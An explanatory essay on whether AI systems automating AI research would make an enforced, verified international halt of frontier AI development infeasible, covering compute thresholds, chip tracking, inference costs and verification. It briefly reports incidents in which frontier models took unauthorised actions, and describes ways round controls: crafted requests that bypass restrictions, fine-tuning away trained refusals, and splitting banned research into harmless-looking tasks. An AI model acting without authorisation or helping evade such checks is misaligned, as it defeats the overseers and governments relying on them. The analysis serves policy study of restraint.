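# Automated AI research and whether AI development can still be halted

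## The claim and the background it needs

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of designing, training and improving new AI models. Until recently, people did nearly all of it, so a government that wanted to stop AI from growing more capable could target those people, the computer chips they needed, or both. AI systems now do a growing share of the work. Some researchers argue that once AI does most AI research, halting AI development will become far harder for governments, and perhaps impossible.

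Peter Barnett writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that if AI systems can automate AI research, restrictions focused on human researchers become "far less effective", and so restraint becomes "far more difficult". Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group whose staff have drafted an international agreement to halt AI development. He gives his reasons at various points in the rest of the paper, and they don't all support the same conclusion.

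Here, a halt means an enforced and verified stop, across companies and countries, to making the most capable AI systems more capable. Barnett's term "restraint" also covers slowing or steering development. He argues that slowing and steering need largely the same mechanisms as a halt, because all three require a state to be able to monitor training within its borders.

### An old argument put to a new use

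The idea that machines might take over the design of machines goes back to the mathematician Irving John Good, who worked with Alan Turing. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, expected an "explosion" once people used a good enough machine to design a better one. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined teaching a machine how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical model. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

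Later writers quote the version of the claim in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good did not want anyone to stop, because he thought human survival depended on building such a machine early. But he attached a condition, reprinted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

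Today's writers keep Good's feedback loop but mostly draw a more cautious lesson from it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite Good in the first sentence of their introduction and end by warning that "the window for action may close" once such an explosion begins. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. The company added that the world would benefit from being able to slow frontier development down, or pause it for a while, if it chose to.

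The modern argument also rests on a weaker assumption than Good's. His machine had to beat people at everything, whereas a system only has to be good at AI research to threaten the ability to halt AI development.

Whether AI is on course for that is disputed. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, starts from the same passage in Good and objects that recent gains are concentrated in tasks such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. He argues that this doesn't show models are improving at the other things self-improvement would require. That seems a fair point about when AI might do all of the research, but it doesn't address whether AI development could still be halted if it did.

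### What goes into a better model

The three inputs that matter most are compute, the labour of researchers and engineers, and data. Compute means the specialised chips that AI runs on and the calculations they perform. Data once meant mostly text from the internet and demonstrations by human experts. In mathematics and coding, as Chan and colleagues describe, models now also generate their own attempts and learn from which ones succeed. Barnett's plan for a halt does not try to control data, so the argument depends on compute and labour.

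Developers use compute in two ways. Training makes a model, and inference runs the finished model to do work. What training produces is the weights, a very large file of numbers that anyone who holds it can copy like any other file. Barnett puts the weights of the leading openly available models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. He also gives the figures that make the difference between training and inference so important for a halt. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of only a few chips can run it afterwards. (A few chips run only a small number of copies. A research staff made of thousands of copies would need many more.)

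Labour produces algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Barnett cites estimates of its pace that range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone produced a 7.2-fold saving in compute, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

Anthropic divides the work of AI development into engineering, which covers writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training runs, and research, which covers deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next. The judgement that research requires is often called research taste. In mid-2026 Anthropic reported that its models could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still fell well short of them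 at choosing goals. A company in that position can do far more research with the same staff but can't yet do without them, which matters for a halt that works through people.

### What a halt would consist of

Barnett measures everything against a single plan, which he and his colleagues had set out a year earlier in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The plan calls for a coalition led by the United States and China, and has four main components.

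The agreement would set a training compute threshold, a legal limit on the number of calculations used to train one model. It would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The upper limit is strict enough to rule out a model like China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times that many operations by the same paper's estimate.

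To enforce the threshold, states would gather AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips as they leave the factory. Outside those centres, nobody could keep more than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), or their equivalent, together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The agreement would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or undermines the other controls. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but argue that they are unavoidable, because capability comes from both compute and methods, and limiting one would still allow the other to advance.

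Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train on the day the agreement starts. If methods improve threefold a year, after a little over four years the same capability takes only 10<sup>22</sup>, and a developer could train it without asking permission. At sixtyfold a year, the same drop takes less than fourteen months. Barnett concludes that a halt of more than a few months would probably need some restriction on research.

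Those rates come from a period of rapid growth in chips and staff, and they might not hold during a halt. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, expects algorithmic progress to slow during a pause that cuts the effort and experimental compute going into AI. So the arithmetic probably overstates how fast the threshold would erode under a halt that people largely obeyed, but it may understate the danger if somebody keeps running AI systems that do the research.

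The last component is verification between states. The parties don't trust each other, so each needs its own evidence that the others have stopped. Chips are bulky and traceable, and inspectors can visit them. To check on research, Scher and colleagues rely on intelligence gathering, interviews and whistleblowers. This is easier because few people, probably thousands or tens of thousands, have the necessary skills.

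People could keep using existing models during the halt, which would limit what they lose from it. But allowing this makes sense only while no existing model can do AI research well enough to help produce a dangerous successor. Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before such models exist, because afterwards the controls would have to cover inference as well as training.

### Four claims in one

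"Automated research makes a halt impossible" combines at least four claims about the world, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for the others.

1. People stop being a point of control, because AI systems can do the research without them.
2. Compute becomes the only point of control left, and it now includes chips that merely run finished models.
3. AI progress speeds up, so a halt has less time to take effect and each violation gains the violator more.
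4. AI progress becomes harder for outsiders to see.

Barnett directly asserts the loss of control through people. He also writes that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress "through inference alone", which covers both the wider reach of compute controls and the speed-up. He says less about visibility, but observes that companies have more reason to build a research-automating model because its danger may be less apparent than that of a model that can do harm directly. Chan and colleagues make a fuller case about visibility. They point out that companies use the relevant systems internally first, so substantial automation could happen without outsiders noticing.

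Any of these could hold without the others. If AI systems replaced every researcher in a laboratory, but the pace of work depended on how many experiments its chips could run, a government could no longer control the work through its researchers, but progress would continue at much the same speed. If AI instead made each researcher several times as productive but still lacked research taste, progress would speed up, yet a halt could still work through people, perhaps fewer of them than before. In June 2026, Anthropic thought something like this second case was the most likely near future, with people still setting directions and judging results. Secrecy doesn't require acceleration, since a company can also hide slow progress.

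Unlike the other claims, the claim about compute partly works in favour of a halt. Under full recursive self-improvement, Anthropic expects the pace of progress to depend entirely on the availability of compute or the speed at which AI systems find new efficiencies. Automated researchers, unlike human ones, can't keep thinking when their data centre is switched off. So if states could account for the chips, automation would give them a stronger means of halting AI development than they have now. But a few chips are enough to run a model, so states would have to account for a very large number of them.

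### Harder, infeasible, irreversible

Writers on this subject conflate three conclusions. A halt becomes harder when it requires more money, intrusion or political effort. It becomes infeasible when no effort that governments could realistically make would give them enough assurance. Barnett's example of infeasibility is a world in which a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a dangerous model. A development is irreversible when nobody can undo it, whatever its effect on a halt.

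Whether a change is irreversible and whether it makes a halt infeasible are separate questions. Nobody can unlearn a method that reduces the compute needed by a tenth, but a regulator can lower the compute threshold by a tenth in response. A major power might make a halt infeasible by refusing inspections, but it could later change its mind.

Barnett rates fifteen pathways by which governments could lose the option of restraint:

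| Rating | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling (getting more capability by running a model for longer); development of catastrophically dangerous models; their release; release of autonomous AI models |
| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread across many small sites; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change |
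| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; AI companies' influence; states' refusal of verification; lack of deterrence and enforcement |

These are Barnett's own judgements, and he attaches no probabilities to them. He states the claim under the failure of research restrictions, which gets only the middle rating. But building a "catastrophically dangerous" model gets the top rating, and his definition includes a model that can substantially help to develop a directly harmful successor. He treats the creation of such a model's weights as the irreversible step because ordinary training leaves many copies of them on many chips, and no state can currently prove to another that it has deleted them all.

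His map of how the pathways affect one another also contains a loop. A dangerous model makes the failure of research restrictions more damaging. That failure may lead directly to more algorithmic progress, which may lead directly to further dangerous models.

Barnett says that automation would make restraint far more difficult, not quite that it would make a halt impossible. Elsewhere he goes further and lists the race to automate AI R&D among the trends that may "effectively remove" governments' ability to restrain development. His reasoning seems to support the weaker claim well, but the stronger one needs an extra premise, that states could not control inference well enough. He says that containing dangerous models in general "may prove prohibitively difficult". Once somebody has released or stolen a model's weights, he thinks it could become "effectively impossible" to stop people from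 running it, because it could very likely run on a cluster too small for anyone to be monitoring.

Carlsmith shares many of the worries but is less pessimistic. He grants that algorithmic progress is much harder to monitor than chips and that automated R&D could speed it up. He still guesses that a large, committed coalition controlling compute could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years, and perhaps much longer. He considers the problem serious and potentially fatal for pauses that last decades. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about how long a halt has to last. Scher and colleagues want one that could run for decades, while Carlsmith thinks the first few years would be the most valuable.

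Barnett also holds that nobody can identify a clear point of no return in advance. Developers don't know what a model will be able to do before they train it, and no accepted test shows whether a given system could set off dangerous AI development by itself. Governments may learn that they have crossed a threshold only afterward, so he advises them to act early. This is a problem for any proposed marker, meaning a level of AI R&D automation after which a halt is no longer achievable. If Barnett is right, people can still choose a marker and agree to stop short of it, but they won't know how much safety margin that leaves.

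## How a halt can work through researchers, and what automation changes

A government that wants to stop frontier AI research today can go to the people who do it, because there aren't many of them and most work for a handful of companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They added up the people credited on six models and got 2,708, including 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5 and 199 for China's DeepSeek-V3. They then nearly doubled the total to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which don't publish enough detail to count.

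They estimate that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. This estimate rests on weaker evidence, a 2025 remark by David Luan, the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant compute budget to develop a frontier model. The number who could do the work is probably larger than the number he would trust with the money. Beyond this core, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and between several million and tens of millions know the technical basics. How well a halt can work through people depends on which of these groups it has to cover.

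### What states could do with a short list

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose models, training spread across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. An international body would classify each restricted activity as either prohibited or controlled, and controlled activities could continue under monitoring. The agreement would also ban funding, hosting, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Applied work such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery would stay legal.

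To check compliance, the United States and China would interview people who used to do restricted research, track where they now work, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations such as former AI laboratories. Inspectors would also examine the methods used in medium-sized training runs, because a new method would be evidence that someone had done banned research.

A state that wanted to run a secret project anyway would need people who had done this kind of work before, and some of them would have to leave their jobs, avoid their interviews or lie in them. Barnett thinks a government could find it hard to recruit top researchers without anyone noticing. Each recruit could also refuse, or report the project to another government and ask for asylum, which the draft agreement would require its members to offer.

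States have managed weapons scientists this way before. In 1994 several governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs, so they wouldn't sell their skills elsewhere. A 1992 American law had already offered up to 750 visas to Soviet scientists with expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological and other advanced technologies.

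The main obstacles to doing the same with AI researchers are political and practical, not technological. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rate tracking key personnel as having no technological hurdles. But as Barnett points out, researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and a government that won't open its military data centres to inspectors may not open its classified research programmes either. Scher and colleagues concede that states could miss a few researchers working with ordinary hardware on an alternative to today's methods, and that an authoritarian government could misuse a system for tracking researchers.

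### Researchers who refuse

Researchers can use their scarcity without any government's help. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a model. Coxon wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and urged other laboratory researchers to consider whether to put their heads down or "call for different conditions". He gave up his equity to leave (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). According to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), 100 million people saw his posts.

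A month later, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found deep learning, made a more direct appeal in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He granted that people have real reasons to stay, chiefly the information and resources that outsiders lack, but argued that safety work inside the companies wasn't slowing the race enough. He also offered an alternative in LawZero, a non-profit he had founded to develop AI that is meant to be safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. Having such an alternative makes the appeal more useful to a halt, because a researcher who moves to a rival frontier laboratory doesn't reduce frontier development as a whole.

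Companies can replace researchers who resign, so a single resignation slows the work only if replacements are scarce. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes the dilemma that many safety researchers feel they face. If they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they risk taking part in enormous harm. Resigning also removes someone who might have objected from inside the company.

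Staff who act together may have more influence. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. That is about a quarter of the 5,000 that Scher and colleagues estimated a year earlier, though some signatories may not be technical staff and the companies have probably grown. Partly in response, according to Nolan, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions. OpenAI told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. The pressure therefore seems to have given the companies some time to investigate, but it has not halted development.

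This leverage depends on the companies needing these researchers. If AI systems can do most of a departing researcher's work, the company loses less when that researcher leaves, and a threat to leave puts less pressure on it. Bengio's appeal might therefore have achieved more a few years earlier, although there were fewer reasons to make it then.

### Skill in people and skill in a file

According to an older argument, control over skilled people could do more than slow the work down. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) concluded from the historical record of nuclear weapons and the recollections of their designers that designing a bomb takes tacit knowledge, which people carry with them and can't fully write down. They argued that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons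 would be "uninvented" in an important though qualified sense. Anyone who wanted them again would have to do something closer to reinventing them than copying them.

They gave the Manhattan Project as an example in The Independent. Its physicists first expected the hard part to be producing plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner even advised Edward Teller against joining the Los Alamos laboratory because bomb design was too simple a job. The laboratory ended up employing thousands of people, and much of their work went into engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

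If AI research is similar, a long halt would partly enforce itself. Researchers would move to other work and eventually retire, and newcomers couldn't continue the research from their papers alone. Even for bombs, this argument has limits, because a weapons programme needs more than skills. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, also lists fissile material, processing plants, money and capable institutions. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, along with its materials and institutions. Still, fading skills would help a halt that had to last for decades.

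Model weights undermine this argument. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the definitions that MacKenzie and Spinardi use. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can put into words or symbols, and so can store and copy in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put into that form and that *therefore* cannot be effectively stored or transferred without involving people who have it.

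Tacit knowledge stored in a model's weights doesn't fade when people stop using it. Nobody can tell what a model has learned about doing research by reading its weights. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) proposes tacit knowledge as a promising way to describe what such systems know, because they contain no explicit rules. Yet anyone who has the weights can copy them perfectly. If somebody stored a capable research model on a drive in 2027 and ran it in 2047, it would have lost none of its skill. To "uninvent" it, states would have to delete every copy and prove to each other that they had done so, which they can't yet do.

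The argument still applies to any skill that the models lack. If people still have to choose the experiments, research taste remains in their heads and could fade during a long halt. But AI may also help such skills spread. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes how language models can uncover tacit knowledge from experts' behaviour and help pass it on to novices. If this worked for AI research, many people outside the current 5,000 could learn to do work that only those 5,000 can do now.

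### Turning chips into researchers

Anyone with enough chips can also run many copies of a model at once. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the compute needed to train a frontier model could run "probably hundreds of thousands" of copies, each producing about ten words a second.

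They expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. This follows from a rule of thumb for how best to scale up language models. When developers have 100 times as much training compute, they should make the model only about ten times as large, so each copy takes about ten times as much compute to run. The larger computing cluster can then run ten times as many copies of the larger model.

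How many human researchers these copies could replace depends mostly on a number that nobody knows. To see this, take 10,000 H100 chips, the low end of the range that Barnett gives for training a frontier model, and assume the following:

1. Each chip performs 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. Figures from Scher and colleagues imply about 10<sup>15</sup> during training, but running a model tends to use chips less efficiently, so the example takes a fifth of that.
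2. The model uses 100 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) to produce each token, which is about three-quarters of a word. Each parameter takes two operations. One chip can then produce 1,000 tokens a second.
3. Each copy produces ten words, or about 13 tokens, a second. One chip can then run 75 copies, and the whole cluster can run 750,000.
4. A copy works 168 hours a week and a person works 40, so one copy puts in the hours of 4.2 people.

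If a copy did as much useful work per second of thinking as an expert, the cluster would match about 3.2 million full-time researchers. But Eth and Davidson warn that the first systems able to automate AI research might need thousands of seconds of thinking to do as much useful work as an expert does in one. They calculate that ten million such copies would initially match only a few thousand experts. The table shows how much the result depends on this ratio. The last column applies the same assumptions to 16 H100s, the draft agreement's limit for an unmonitored cluster.

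| Seconds of model thinking that equal one second of expert thinking | Full-time researchers matched by 10,000 H100s | Full-time researchers matched by 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 million | 5,000 |
| 100 | 32,000 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 3,200 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 320 | 0.5 |

(A cluster of 16 chips would probably run short of memory before it could run all 1,200 copies, so the last column is more of an upper limit.)

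Even at a thousand to one, the larger cluster would do as much thinking as a workforce nearly two-thirds the size of the top companies' entire technical staff in 2025. The ratio would also improve. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of running AI systems doubles about every six months. At that pace, a thousandfold disadvantage would disappear in about five years, or sooner if the automated researchers sped up the efficiency gains.

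These numbers probably overstate what the copies could achieve. Chips can't run the copies and their experiments at the same time. Unlike thousands of people, thousands of copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes. And the example assumes that the model can do the whole job, but 750,000 copies of a model with poor research taste would mostly produce badly chosen experiments.

### Who would be left to control

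A company with such a model would still employ technicians to keep the data centre running, and people to approve the budget and decide which systems got access to the chips. Control through people might therefore move from researchers to operators and executives.

A government that wants a halt could close a company's laboratory if the chief executive obeys the order, without needing the researchers to resign. Executives are few and easy to find, and they have a lot to lose from breaking the law.

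A secret project run by a rival government is harder to stop, because the people in charge are the ones breaking the agreement and legal penalties at home won't deter them. Today, they could still be held back by their need for scarce experts to cooperate. Data-centre technicians are a much weaker check. Their skills are more common, so a government could replace anyone who quit, or staff the site from the start with people it already trusted. Some technicians might not even know what the chips were computing. A technician could still report a hidden data centre to another country, but couldn't stop its research by quitting.

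Control through researchers would weaken, possibly by a lot, well before a company could dismiss all of them without slowing down. Suppose AI lets 50 people do work that used to take 500. A secret project would then have to recruit only 50 people, but other states would still have to keep track of all 5,000 who might be among them. If AI also lets less experienced people do the work, that number could grow towards the 70,000 who attend the conferences.

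### Training models to refuse

Developers could also try to train models to refuse. Barnett and colleagues suggest that a model specification, the document setting out how a developer's model should behave, could prohibit the model from accelerating AI research. If developers successfully trained this rule into a model, it would apply to every copy. That is a clear advantage over relying on the conscience of researchers, who decide to refuse one at a time and often sacrifice a great deal by doing so.

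They rate the idea's technological readiness as high, meaning that it faces no technological hurdles to implementation. That rating seems right for writing the rule, but too high if the rule is supposed to stop a determined violator.

To begin with, the training would have to work reliably, and current methods don't guarantee this. Scher and colleagues note that users can fairly easily craft requests that get around a developer's restrictions. Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote in a thread after Coxon's resignation that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (quoted in Nolan).

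The model would also have to recognise prohibited research. Much of AI research is ordinary programming and data analysis, and the draft agreement would allow much applied work that looks similar. Somebody could divide a banned project into small tasks that each seemed harmless. A rule broad enough to catch them all would probably block a lot of legitimate work too.

Even if a model refused reliably, anyone with its weights might be able to remove the refusal by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further. To prevent this, developers would need either to keep the weights secure or to make models that nobody could fine-tune for dangerous work. Barnett and colleagues rate weight security as medium, meaning that it needs significant effort before it works in the real world. They rate models that resist fine-tuning as low, meaning that no functional prototype exists.

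Refusal is therefore more useful against customers who can reach a model only through its developer's servers than against the developer, against which it is least useful because the developer has the weights, knows how to retrain them and may have the most to gain from automated research. To enforce the rule on a developer, inspectors would have to confirm which model its chips were running.

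## What a halt must control once models can do the research

The draft agreement from Scher and colleagues assumes that no existing model can do much AI research. A model that could do this research would keep finding better methods wherever someone ran it, so inspectors would need to know which models were running and where.

### Thousands of chips to train, a few to run

Barnett puts the number of chips needed to train a frontier model at 10,000 to 100,000, which is 625 to 6,250 times the 16 H100s that an owner could legally keep out of inspectors' view.

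Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them, enough to hold one copy of a leading open model, whose weights take up about 1,000 gigabytes. A hardware limit far too low for training a frontier model today can therefore still allow people to run one.

| | Before a research-capable model exists | After one exists |
|---|---|---|
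| What inspectors must find | Clusters large enough to train a dangerous model | Every cluster that could run the model, which may mean a few chips, and every copy of the weights |
| What they must monitor | Whether chips are training a model, and how large the training run is | Also which model the chips are running, or what work it is doing |
| What may keep running | All existing models | Only models that can't do the research, and perhaps nothing at sites where inspectors can't tell |
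| What a violator needs | Thousands of chips for months, and scarce researchers | A copy of the weights, and enough chips to run it |

The right-hand column may overstate how useful small violations are. 16 H100s might match about five researchers or about 5,000, depending on how efficiently the model reasons. In the less efficient case, a violator who wanted thousands of automated researchers would need about 10,000 chips, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site that large.

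### Finding the chips

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at the policy institute RAND, any verification scheme must establish four things: that operators described their computing truthfully, that the work they described complies with the rules, that the listed data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no large data centre is missing from the list. A violator can try to evade whichever check is least likely to catch them, so the scheme is only about as reliable as its weakest check.

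The draft agreement would first require each country to register every cluster above the 16-chip limit within 120 days, giving its location, the type and number of chips and, where possible, their serial numbers. The country would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

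Barnett and colleagues rate technological readiness as high for tracking chip shipments, medium for gathering chips into declared data centres, and low for chips that can prove their location remotely.

New chips are easier to track than existing ones because they come from a small number of factories, while some existing chips lack accurate records. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. They think finding a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy and finding one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. They set their threshold at 16 chips partly because a lower one would be even harder to enforce.

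So the search finds clusters large enough to train a model more reliably than the smaller ones that are enough to run it. Missing a few small clusters is probably tolerable before a research-capable model exists. Afterwards, the research could continue on any cluster the search missed, if only slowly.

Physical inspection is the most mature part of the scheme. Barnett and colleagues rate the maturity of both periodic and continuous oversight of data centres as high. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear material in a similar way, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at sites around the world. The draft agreement adds challenge inspections for undeclared sites. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours and could face up to 20 of these inspections a year.

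The draft also requires the executive council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, to approve each challenge inspection by consensus. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. Each would still have its intelligence services and would draw conclusions if the other refused an inspection. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. Still, the power to block inspections seems a serious gap in an agreement that exists mainly because the two countries don't trust each other.

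### Working out what the chips are doing

An inspector in a data centre can count the chips but can't see what they are computing. If a halt restricts only training, a rough idea of what they are computing may be enough. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that run one. If inspectors ensure that only slow cables connect the chips, the owner can still serve customers with existing models but can't practically train a large new one. Inspectors could also measure power use, heat and network traffic.

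Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of data-centre-level monitoring and restriction as high. Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They consider it valuable to distinguish training from inference by measurements such as power draw, but think this is too coarse to enforce a rule against a specific kind of development or use. These judgements are compatible, because rough measurements might show that a site isn't training a large model without showing which model it is running.

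The distinction between training and inference is becoming less clear because developers now train models partly on outputs those models produce during inference. Barnett also warns that better methods for spreading training across many sites would weaken a regime that relies on detecting large, tightly connected clusters.

Once a research-capable model exists, inspectors could monitor inference by looking for prohibited work, such as AI research or the design of biological weapons, or by checking that the chips run only models on an approved list. Checking against a list would be easier for inspectors, because they wouldn't have to decide whether a given programming task counts as AI research. But someone would have to decide which models are too weak to help with that research, and there is no accepted test for this.

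To check the list, operators could log what their chips did, and inspectors could rerun a random sample of the logged work on chips they trusted. An approved model given the same input should produce roughly the same output. Inspectors would also have to check that the logs were complete, perhaps by comparing the logged work with the total computing implied by the site's power use.

Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways of doing all this, none of which was ready in 2025:

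- **Features built into the chips** could sign a record of which model produced which output. This would give the clearest view of what a chip was doing. A limited version already exists, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used related technology in a pilot with Anthropic, to test a model without exposing secret information. But Baker and colleagues think the security features of current and next-generation chips are unlikely to withstand a determined state. Replacing four million H100s with something safer would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.
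- **Network taps** would copy a sample of the data that passes between chips. Engineers could add some versions to existing data centres, but the most powerful ones need redesigned hardware next to the chips.
- **Sensors outside the chips** would measure things like power draw and compare them with what the declared work should have needed. Their readings are imprecise, so they suit rules under which a small amount of undeclared computing does little harm.

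Some proposals go further and would make chips enforce the rules themselves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes offline licensing in its "Compute Pause Button". In one version, a chip slows down unless it regularly receives a new licence, which the regulator issues only while the owner complies. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of their mechanisms are not ready, particularly those that need hardware changes. In 2026 Barnett was still calling for chip monitoring to advance beyond "prototypes and demonstrations".

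Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence need the least preparation, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge that automation could leave fewer people to talk. That would weaken these methods while the technical methods that might replace them still need years of work.

Their analysis covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months, but they say it isn't clear that a frontier model has to run at that scale to be dangerous. They suggest that only the on-chip features and the network taps might also work for small deployments. Such deployments would involve too few people for the human methods to be reliable, and could fall within the sensors' margin of error.

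Capable AI systems might also make verification easier. Baker and colleagues suggest AI auditors that could investigate a data centre's records as flexibly as a human inspector and then have their memories wiped to protect the owner's secrets. Rival governments would have to trust the same auditor.

### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

Suppose a company trains a model that can do research, its government decides this was a mistake, and the company deletes every copy. Even if the government is sincere, it cannot prove to a rival that the copies were deleted.

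Arms control has often dealt with things that inspectors can watch being destroyed. Countries have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. Anyone can see that a destroyed plant is gone, and rebuilding it takes time and materials. But an inspector who watches an engineer delete a model learns only that one copy is gone. To rule out other copies, the inspector would need to know the history of every device that could have held the weights since training began.

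Ordinary training makes that history very long because it leaves copies on many chips and saved snapshots of the unfinished model. Tamper-proof logs would help if somebody had kept them from the first day. Even then, as Barnett points out, the weights might be recoverable from the hardware, and the developer is better placed than any outsider to recover them.

Barnett thinks creating a research-capable model should trigger, at a minimum, monitoring of the developer's inference and continued surveillance to make sure the weights don't leave. Even this might come too late, because someone could have copied the weights before the surveillance began. A rival therefore has to plan as if a copy survives. It would also have a reason to keep a research-capable model of its own as insurance, which would leave both sides with the same problem.

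This is partly why verification proposals concentrate on chips. Baker and colleagues prefer to account for computing because stored data and algorithms take up so little physical space. A more ambitious approach would encrypt a model's weights so that only approved chips could decrypt them. If that worked, inspectors could control the model by controlling those chips, and a copy would be useless on any others. But the protection would have to be in place before training produced the first usable weights, and Barnett and colleagues give a low rating to models that run only on specific hardware.

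The draft agreement restricts older models less. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded its training threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and developers had openly released the weights of many. Scher and colleagues accept that states can't prevent people from using those models. They would instead ban further training of an existing model with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations. This is a reasonable compromise for models that can't do much research, but it wouldn't contain a model that was dangerous without modification.

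### How long a small cluster stays harmless

The 16-chip limit works because small clusters are slow. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the point at which a training run needs approval, and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, the point at which training is banned. This protection weakens as better training methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations.

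A model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today exceeds the draft agreement's limit by a factor of 100. Sixteen H100s running at standard 16-bit precision and 40% of their maximum speed perform about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations a year, so they would need about 500 years to train it.

If better methods cut the number of operations needed by a factor of *g* every year, a run started after *t* years would take the cluster 500/*g*<sup>*t*</sup> years. The cluster can finish within a year once *g*<sup>*t*</sup> reaches 500, which happens at *t* = ln 500 / ln *g*. The table applies this to three rates within the range that Barnett cites. It also shows when the number of operations needed for the same capability would fall below the draft agreement's two main thresholds.

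| Operations needed for the same capability fall to | Threefold gains a year | Tenfold | Sixtyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup>, above which the agreement bans training | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| 2 × 10<sup>23</sup>, a year's work for 16 H100s | 5.7 years | 2.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 10<sup>22</sup>, below which nobody needs approval | 8.4 years | 4.0 years | 2.2 years |

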